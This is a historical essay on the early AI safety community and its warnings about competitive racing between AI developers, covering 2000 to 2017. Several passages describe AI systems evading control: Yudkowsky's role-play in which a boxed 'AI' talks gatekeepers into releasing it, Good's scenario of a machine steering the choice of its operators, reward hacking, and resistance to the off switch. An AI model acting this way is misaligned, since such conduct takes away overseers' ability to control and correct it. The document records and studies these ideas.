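# The early AI safety community and its warnings about competitive racing

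## From mailing lists to research institutes, 2000 to 2014

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. For most of the twentieth century, a few mathematicians and a larger number of novelists wrote about the problem, but no organisation worked on it. By the end of 2014, the field had institutes in Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and the Boston area, a handful of wealthy donors and a bestselling book. Members of this small network also warned that developers competing to build advanced AI first would skimp on precautions. People still disagree about whether the warning was right and whether those who gave it helped cause the race.

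Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost everything a capable human mind can do, unlike a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The word came into use only in the 2010s, and earlier writers spoke of "friendly" AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

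### Good's argument

The argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and friend of Alan Turing. Later writers cite Good for warning of danger, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

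Good's argument needs a further premise, that each generation of machines can make the next improvement about as easily as the last one did, so Gizmodo is too generous in calling it a simple and elegant proof. If the difficulty of improvements grows faster than the machines' intelligence, progress levels off and there is no intelligence explosion. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make on the condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

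Good took that condition seriously. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects his other remarks on the subject. lukeprog is the forum handle of Luke Muehlhauser, an executive director of the Singularity Institute. In 1959 Good thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination. In 1970 he explained that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted someone to start an association to discuss safeguards, and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980.

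Competition was also part of the argument early on. lukeprog quotes a 1966 book by Cade, who expected the major nations to have to choose between surrendering control to machines and being dominated by nations that already had.

### The Singularity Institute

Thirty years after Good asked for an association, one of roughly the kind he had in mind grew out of an internet mailing list. The Extropians list, which started in 1991, was a meeting place for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lengthen human lives. By lukeprog's account, it hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas later appeared in the published work of Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. The word "singularity" came into wide use at about the same time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took the word from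 John von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress and used it for the creation of superhuman intelligence.

Many transhumanists looked forward to that event, and at first Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about sooner. In July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". By its account, Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, when he concluded that giving such a system human values would be a separate problem.

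The institute's official purpose changed more slowly. Until 2006 its tax filings gave that purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky's 2006 mailing-list post *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* included a press release that still gave the main goal as ensuring "the creation of beneficial AI". The new worry most likely changed what kind of AI the founders wanted to build well before it ended their plan to build one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's aim simply as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

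Yudkowsky also took up Good's point about the off switch in a role-play. He played an AI locked inside a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Timelines Wiki lists three sessions between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI in each. The last was with Carl Shulman, who later wrote about AI races. Three conversations between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the view that no sensible gatekeeper would ever give way.

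The institute reached a larger audience through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it set up in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford, with sponsors including Thiel's hedge fund and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. By October 2009, a weekend ticket in New York cost $498 and more than 800 people came, according to Forbes (2009), which also reported that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000. On stage, Thiel said it was natural to get on board once he heard about the Singularity. Yudkowsky told the same audience that "it never occurred to me not to save the world", according to The New Atlantis.

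The programmes in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* include talks on life extension, brain uploading and robot swarms. The 2010 speakers included the magician James Randi, as well as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn both spoke in 2011, and started an institute together in 2014. The Singularity Institute later handed the conference over to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. In Singularity University's announcement, Muehlhauser said that money from the handover would help pay for technical research, that he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion. The name change also put some distance between the institute's research and the transhumanist scene that had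 produced it.

### Oxford, LessWrong and effective altruism

Bostrom took the academic route, and by 2005 he was at Oxford. The IT entrepreneur James Martin was then giving the university over £70 million, its largest gift up to that time. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian, and the two men lodged in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit.

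AI was not yet the main focus of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, because the European Union would pay for that. Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60 per cent of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016. Amlin, a reinsurance company, gave another 20 per cent for a collaboration on systemic risk in insurance, and private donors gave the rest. Sandberg admits that FHI did some of its research to bring in money.

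FHI's most consequential early act may have been starting the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. It began as a group project, with the economist Robin Hanson as a leading contributor, and Yudkowsky used it for a long series of posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Those posts grew into LessWrong, a community forum that opened in 2009. Its readers, who came to call themselves rationalists, could join the discussion without a university post or a Summit ticket. A 2008 conference in Oxford covered AI alongside other global catastrophes, and Yudkowsky spoke there.

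The effective altruism movement was also taking shape in the same offices. It tries to work out, with evidence and argument, which uses of time and money do the most good. Toby Ord, an FHI researcher, was one of its founders and co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income. According to Sandberg, effective altruists adopted FHI's concern with existential risk, and FHI began to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the greatest difference. Effective altruist donors later became the institute's largest source of funds.

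### What AI researchers thought in 2009

Few of these people built AI systems. AI researchers looked into the matter in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on long-term futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI. After months of emails and calls, the panel met in late February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to address the hazards of recombinant DNA.

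Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. It also saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some panelists wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate its likelihood.

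Horvitz and Selman's interim report offers little argument for the panel's relaxed view. Its main support is the pace of the field, which they said AI scientists found somewhat disappointing. That was accurate in 2009 but a poor basis for judging the long term. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces that long-running study back to the panel.

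### Cambridge, Boston and the donors

The next two institutes had more established backers. Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, met Tallinn by chance. Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price introduced him to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and in 2012 the three proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price acknowledged that the ideas could seem like science fiction, but argued that this was itself dangerous because it kept people from seriously investigating real risks. For a while the centre was mostly a list of distinguished supporters, including the physicist Stephen Hawking. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page.

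Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May. FLI launched publicly on 24 May at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Volunteers, coordinated by Krakovna, ran the organisation at first, according to FLI's *About us*.

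The field was tiny. As late as August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Timelines Wiki names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders before 2013. The same few people also filled different roles across the institutes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director, and Tallinn helped to found two of the four institutes and occasionally visited a third.

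Critics have since criticised the field for this closeness. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) summarises their complaint that ties to effective altruism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. The early history partly supports this complaint, since so many of the leading figures came from one mailing list and one blog. It also supports a milder explanation. The leading AI researchers who examined the subject in 2009 mostly thought it remote, which left it to the few who disagreed.

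### 2014

The book that brought the subject to a wider audience began as a chapter in a more general work on existential risks, which Bostrom started writing in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and FHI shifted its focus to AI along with the book. The institute wound down most of its work on human enhancement and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI, where Hassabis gave a talk and an early manuscript of the book circulated among the guests.

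In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI could advance very quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that the result could be an immensely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. The second claim rests on the ideas that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims and that an agent with almost any aim has reason to protect itself and gather resources. His standard illustration is a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. GiveWell, a charity evaluator then looking into the topic for donors, stressed that the AI in this story understands perfectly well what people wanted, which readers often miss. It does harm because it pursues the goal they actually gave it. Bostrom also discussed how rivalry between projects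 could make them less cautious, which FHI colleagues were studying at the same time.

GiveWell had many doubts about the scenario, which requires an AI with very broad abilities that acts as an agent, choosing actions by their expected consequences. Narrower systems or mere tools might come first and change the situation. The last stretch of progress might also be slow, since chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. This bears directly on the premise missing from Good's argument. GiveWell nonetheless judged the risks plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify preparation. It had looked hard for a sophisticated case against preparing and was largely unconvinced by what it found. It thought many critics were arguing against a scenario of machines with hostile emotions, which Bostrom had not proposed.

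*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Timelines Wiki lists Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among those who brought AI safety to mainstream attention in 2014. Hawking was an adviser to CSER, and Musk publicly praised Bostrom's book and soon gave money to FHI. Bill Gates also praised the book, and Sam Altman, who at 29 had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. By the end of 2015 Altman and Musk had launched their own AI laboratory, OpenAI.

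## The meetings of 2015 to 2017 and who attended them

*Superintelligence* had taken the argument to the public, but AI researchers and the people who worried about their work still had little contact with each other. In January 2015 FLI, then less than a year old, brought the two groups together in Puerto Rico. That meeting produced an open letter and the field's first formal grants competition, and a larger meeting followed in California two years later. Between the two meetings, researchers at companies and universities turned some of the old worries into problems that could be studied in machine learning.

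### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The conference, called The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges, ran from 2 to 5 January in San Juan. Its goal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to find research directions that would help people gain AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. Nine of the eleven members of the organising committee worked in AI, including DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee also included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, and Horvitz and Selman, who had led the AAAI panel of 2009. Tallinn, FLI and CSER supplied the money and organisational support.

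Four three-hour sessions followed a morning of overview talks. They covered the economic effects of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The early afternoons were free for small groups on the beach. The organisers deferred all questions about machines' goals, the most contentious subject, to "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks in that session, and Legg, Vinge, Yudkowsky and the roboticist Murray Shanahan joined the panel. None of the questions printed in the programme concerned competition between developers.

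FLI admitted no journalists, kept the meeting private until it was over, and invoked the Chatham House rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. FLI's version was stricter and barred sharing anyone's talks or statements without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) notes that most speakers later posted their talks, and the programme links to slides for 13 of the 17, but not for Hassabis or Musk. *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015) reported that Musk had discussed the intelligence explosion, which the programme also shows. The public record therefore covers the subjects and many of the prepared arguments, but not the panels or the conversations on the beach. That makes it hard to check Yudkowsky's later claim that a spirit of cooperation had begun to form before OpenAI's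 launch broke it.

More is known about who attended. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has short biographies of 77 participants. They are grouped below by main affiliation.

| Main affiliation | People | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| University AI and computer science | 20 | Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Richard Sutton, Paul Christiano |
| Safety institutes (FHI, MIRI, FLI, CSER) | 18 | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark |
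| Companies | 17 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Ilya Sutskever |
| Law and economics | 7 | Ryan Calo, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson |
| Donors and investors | 6 | Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Howie Lempel |
| Other, mostly philosophy and the sciences | 9 | Wendell Wallach, Christof Koch |

Some of these placements are debatable, since Musk ran two companies and Tallinn had helped found two of the safety institutes. The total is also approximate. The caption to the group photograph names seven people missing from the list, including the writer Sam Harris, and five people on the list are not in the photograph. About 80 people probably came.

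Nearly a quarter of the listed participants came from safety institutes, a large share for a field with so few employees. Bostrom and Yudkowsky now had an audience that included Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Russell was most important as a go-between, because he was a leading AI researcher who took the loss-of-control argument seriously. The organisers gave him the overview talk on the long-term future of AI. Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, left later that year to co-found OpenAI.

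Eleven of the 17 people from industry on the list worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, and two more came from Vicarious, a start-up trying to build human-level AI. Nobody on the list worked for Facebook, Microsoft, IBM or a Chinese company. Horvitz of Microsoft had helped to plan the conference, but his name is not on the list and he is not in the photograph. If the participants did reach an understanding about developing AI carefully, most of the companies that would have needed to follow it were absent.

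### The open letter

The letter drew a much wider group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, along with a longer document on research priorities. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports more than 70 initial signatories. The total soon passed 5,000, and the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now gives it as 11,251. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, and was behind most of the recent progress in AI. Horvitz, Norvig, DeepMind's founders, Hawking, Musk and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia also signed.

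The open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is mildly worded. It says that AI is progressing steadily, that it might help to end disease and poverty, and that research on making it "robust and beneficial" is important and timely. It sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or competition, but it does describe the commercial incentive behind competition. Once AI systems make money, it says, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment in research. The letter calls this a "virtuous cycle". The same incentive would make it costly for a company to slow down.

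The accompanying *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) lists many research topics as examples rather than a complete agenda, and includes superintelligence, which the letter leaves out. As quoted by GiveWell, it cites the 2009 panel's findings and then suggests work on superintelligence that could either extend or criticise MIRI's approach. A signatory could support all of this without believing that superintelligence was near, or even possible.

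GiveWell noticed the ambiguity. It reasoned that if the signatories really did think loss of control deserved research, their opinion was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then people well placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, which was also a reason to invest in preparation. The second half of this argument is weaker, because inattention among experts shows that a question is neglected but doesn't show how dangerous the technology is. The letter does establish that by 2015 a prominent AI researcher could publicly support safety research without embarrassment.

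### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, four days after the date on CSER's notice, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. The letter may have determined when he made the pledge, but his concern predated it, since he was already an adviser to CSER. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

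According to GiveWell, FLI's call for proposals divided the computer science research into four parts. Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. Validity means ensuring that a system with those properties does not behave in unwanted ways, and Bostrom's paperclip factory would be a failure of validity. Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns how people can keep meaningful authority over a running system.

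About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million between them. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over periods of up to three years. The projects that Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, describes include:

- three on systems that learn what people want by watching how they behave, including work at Berkeley and Oxford;
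- one at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values;
- one by Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon on AI systems that explain their decisions;
- one by Dietterich on systems that notice when they face a situation their designers did not foresee;
- one by Heather Roff on keeping AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports sums of $136,000 for the weapons study and $1.5 million for a new policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

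Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making programme then attached to GiveWell, gave the other $1,186,000. Its staff explained the decision in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). They thought good applicants would otherwise go unfunded and lose interest in the field. They also wanted to fix an accounting problem. Musk had required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so projects lasting only one or two years would have left part of the later money unspent.

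According to the review, FLI had told finalists that a $100,000 project had a much better chance of being funded than a $250,000 one, which in turn had a much better chance than a $500,000 one. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. GiveWell had not been able to ask them why, but it suspected that the small grants and long application forms had put them off, and that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. If GiveWell was right, the competition failed to reach some of the researchers whose methods were advancing fastest.

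GiveWell also disclosed its staff's ties to the applicants. Five applicants were or had been associated with FHI, where the GiveWell analyst Nick Beckstead had worked. Dewey, an FHI fellow who helped to run the competition, was Beckstead's friend. Nate Soares, the new head of MIRI, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Neither the ties nor their disclosure shows whether the judging was fair, but most of the named projects went to established university researchers. GiveWell thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. The field was so small that it would have been difficult to find knowledgeable judges with no friends among the applicants.

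### How small the field was

GiveWell's August 2015 review of AI risks, published for Open Philanthropy, put MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, based on MIRI's 2014 revenue of $1,237,557 and FHI's approximate budget for 2013. It gave no figures for CSER, FLI and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study because they were too new. Spread over three years, the $7 million in grants came to about $2.3 million a year, slightly more than MIRI and FHI together were spending. Some of the grant money went to those same two institutes, so the competition did not quite double the field's funding.

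Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) described the two universities' award as a £1 million grant that would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

When FLI announced the new programme's grants, Tegmark said in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015) that the growing power of technology was racing against the wisdom with which people manage it. Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, which needs steering as well as acceleration once it picks up speed. Neither image involved competition between companies. GiveWell's review came closer to the subject of competitive racing by warning that a nation might react to advances it expected from another, and that this could upset nuclear deterrence. Its scientific adviser Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher,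 thought such military risks might be among the most serious and least studied.

### Safety research enters machine learning

Amodei had helped GiveWell assess the FLI applications, and he believed work on existing learning systems could reduce later risks. In June 2016 he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The six came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Steinhardt and Christiano, both graduate students, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting.

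The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that arises from the way people design or train a system. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that one could usefully study accidents without invoking superintelligence, and took most of their examples from an imaginary cleaning robot. They set out five problems:

- Avoiding side effects: a robot told to move a box across a room should not knock over a vase on the way, even though nobody mentioned the vase.
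- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up, or stop looking, instead of cleaning.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check everything a system does, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: a robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: a system trained in one setting, such as an office, should behave sensibly or recognise its limits in another, such as a factory.

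The first two problems come from giving a system the wrong objective, which had also been Bostrom's concern. But a graduate student could study them by training a small program, watching it exploit a badly written reward and testing a remedy, whereas nobody could experiment on a machine that converts the Earth into paperclips. Making the problems testable in this way was probably the paper's main contribution, since several of them were old ones. Amodei's biography in *Participants & Attendees* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's list for its conference that year, describes the approach as "pragmatic and empirical".

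A sceptic could reply that the connection to superintelligence is only an assumption. Methods that stop a simple robot from cheating may fail on a system clever enough to understand the test, and the paper did not prove that they would carry over. It argued for starting with existing systems because they were available to study, and because the same kinds of failure would matter more as people gave AI systems more to do.

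In August 2016, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly as much as Musk's share of the 2015 round. CHAI also employed people from the older institutes. Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, was a visiting postdoctoral researcher there and listed how to avoid arms races between nations and companies among his interests.

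Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and his Berkeley colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel applied this idea to the problem that had troubled Good. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth U to its human user, but does not know whether U is positive or negative. If the robot acts immediately, it expects a value of E[U], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and leaves the off switch to the user, a rational user will allow the action only when U is above zero, so the robot expects E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. A robot whose goal is to do what its user wants therefore has no reason to disable the switch, and usually has a reason to leave it alone.

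The result depends on the robot's uncertainty about U, because a robot that is sure of U gains nothing by waiting. If the user makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting. The model also leaves out Good's more devious possibility, that the machine would influence the choice of its operators. Still, the early discussions had lacked results like this, with assumptions that anyone could see and try changing.

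### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held its second conference at Asilomar, the site of the 2009 panel. The winners of the 2015 grants presented their work from 3 to 5 January, and the main conference, Beneficial AI 2017, then ran until 8 January. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among the sponsors.

About twice as many people came as in Puerto Rico. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, puts the number at 150, and the names in Conn's account add up to slightly more. The mix of companies had changed even more. Google sent its co-founder Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of its parent company. LeCun came from Facebook, Andrew Ng from Baidu, and others from Apple, IBM and Microsoft. Altman, Sutskever, Amodei, Christiano, Jack Clark and Catherine Olsson came from OpenAI, which had not existed at the time of the first meeting.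 Amodei and Clark later left to help found Anthropic, another AI company. For a few days, the heads or senior researchers of most of the leading Western AI developers were in one place with the people who had been warning about their work.

By this time competition was also on the agenda. Bostrom spoke about how the problem of controlling AI interacts with strategy and governance, and about whether developers should publish their work openly. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he and his colleagues had recently published reports on these questions and on race dynamics in AI research. Critch and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who studied the global politics of AI, gave short talks at the workshop.

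The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the Asilomar conference to agree on a set of principles. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began by collecting opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI. They condensed these into a draft list, surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, wrote new principles and sometimes produced several versions of one principle. In a final survey, all the participants rated how far they supported each version. FLI kept only those with at least 90 per cent support, which left 23. They cover research, ethics and long-term issues, and one is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another, headed "AI Arms Race", is about lethal autonomous weapons, not competition between AI companies.

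A 90 per cent threshold gives any minority of more than a tenth a veto, so it favours wording that people with different opinions can all accept. One example is Capability Caution, the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but complained that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Both men signed, which shows they agreed that nobody knew the limits, but not that they agreed about what to do next.

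Another difficulty, according to Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, was that the participants were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity" (Stanford CIS, *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). The principles drew support outside the conference, and more than 1,500 people had signed them by the end of January, according to CSER (2017).

### Who was not invited

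Both conferences were by invitation. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this let experts, donors and executives define the problem before the public had a say. In their view, the Asilomar process strengthened industry's control over the rules for its own products and promoted longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a major moral priority.

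Some of their evidence is poor. They put attendance at more than 1,000, several times the true number. They also claim that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, although the Capability Caution principle was worded to avoid that assumption. The programme was also less closed than they suggest. The governance panel included the heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, as well as people from Human Rights Watch and the United Nations. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI and had organised a White House symposium on its near-term consequences, spoke on law.

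Their main criticism still holds after these corrections. None of the listed participants in Puerto Rico was a serving government official, and none gave an employer in Asia, Africa or Latin America. At Asilomar, Ng was the only speaker from a Chinese company. Economists talked about workers whose jobs AI might change, but nobody represented those workers. The main funders were also in no hurry to involve legislators. GiveWell wrote in 2015 that it would be premature to campaign for regulation, because people understood the risks and policy options so poorly. That was a reasonable judgement about a young field, but it meant relying mostly on the companies' good intentions.

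Because the 2017 meeting was held at Asilomar, it was natural to compare it with the biologists' meeting there in 1975, which Blue and Hogan describe in detail. The biologists had voluntarily stopped some of their experiments before they met, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made following their recommendations a condition of research funding. At a 25th-anniversary meeting, which some of the original organisers attended, the participants concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because so many scientists by then had commercial interests in the outcome. The AI developers of 2017 had such interests from the beginning. They had not paused any work before the meeting, and no funding agency was prepared to enforce what they signed.

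## The view that competition makes developers cut safety

In 2017, the Asilomar participants agreed that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The worry behind that principle was about a decade old by then. According to the argument, a developer who fears losing to a rival will take fewer precautions than it would alone, even knowing that an accident could ruin everyone. Racing here means competition in which developers reduce precautions in order to be first. The earliest versions of the argument were only about who would build advanced AI first, and later versions added the temptation to be careless.

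### From Yudkowsky to Shulman

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2007) considered an AI that could rewrite itself and might jump from modest to far superhuman abilities. He thought such a jump would produce a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the goals of whichever mind makes the jump first. His example was humans, who in evolutionary terms were barely ahead of chimpanzees but ended up with all the technology. On this view, someone has to build a safe AI before anyone else builds one carelessly, but not every AI has to be safe.

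Yudkowsky sorted plans by how many people have to go along with them. A single well-funded group can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian strategy needs most of a field or a society, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone, which he considered hopeless. Speeding up a good technology is local, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and stopping it altogether usually has to be unanimous. He therefore favoured a local strategy of working out how to build a friendly AI. He warned that the danger would grow with time, because cheaper computing lets people build AI with less understanding but does nothing to make it friendly.

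In this account, Yudkowsky blamed the lack of precautions on inattention rather than competition, since AI researchers in 2006 did not regard friendliness as part of their problem. The work of Carl Shulman, one of the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's role-play, added to the argument developers who understand the danger and skimp on precautions anyway.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addresses a dispute over whether regulation could slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Several writers had called for such rules, but believers in a coming singularity replied that the rules would fail because countries compete. Some pointed to the failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the paper examines how far that comparison holds. The philosopher David Chalmers heard a similar argument when he spoke to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. In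 a footnote quoted in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he recalls their consensus that the US government would not block AI as too dangerous, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) also explained why a race to build AI could be worse than the race to build the atomic bomb. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a country that was a few years late could still catch up. During an intelligence explosion, though, a lead of a few months might amount to many generations of technology, enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely. Governments would have strong reasons to want that lead or to deny it to others.

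Shulman and Armstrong also argued that an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe while its makers were still developing it, whereas a nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when someone uses it. Such an accident would threaten all of humanity, but the rewards of being first would go to one party. They called this a collective action problem, meaning that each party gains by taking a risk that falls mostly on others. As an example of a trade-off between speed and safety, they said that giving an AI more computing power speeds up progress but makes it impossible for people to supervise the system in detail.

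They added that the countries that thought the danger was smallest, or were most careless about it, would be the most likely to take the lead. This is a separate mechanism that works even if nobody lowers their standards, because when developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one tends to win the race.

Shulman and Armstrong considered only races between states. A reader who commented on their abstract asked whether a corporate race deserved attention too, and suggested IBM as an example. Their argument also depended heavily on AI improving quickly, as Yudkowsky's had. If AI improves gradually, a lead of a few months is worth much less, and there is much less reason to take risks to get it.

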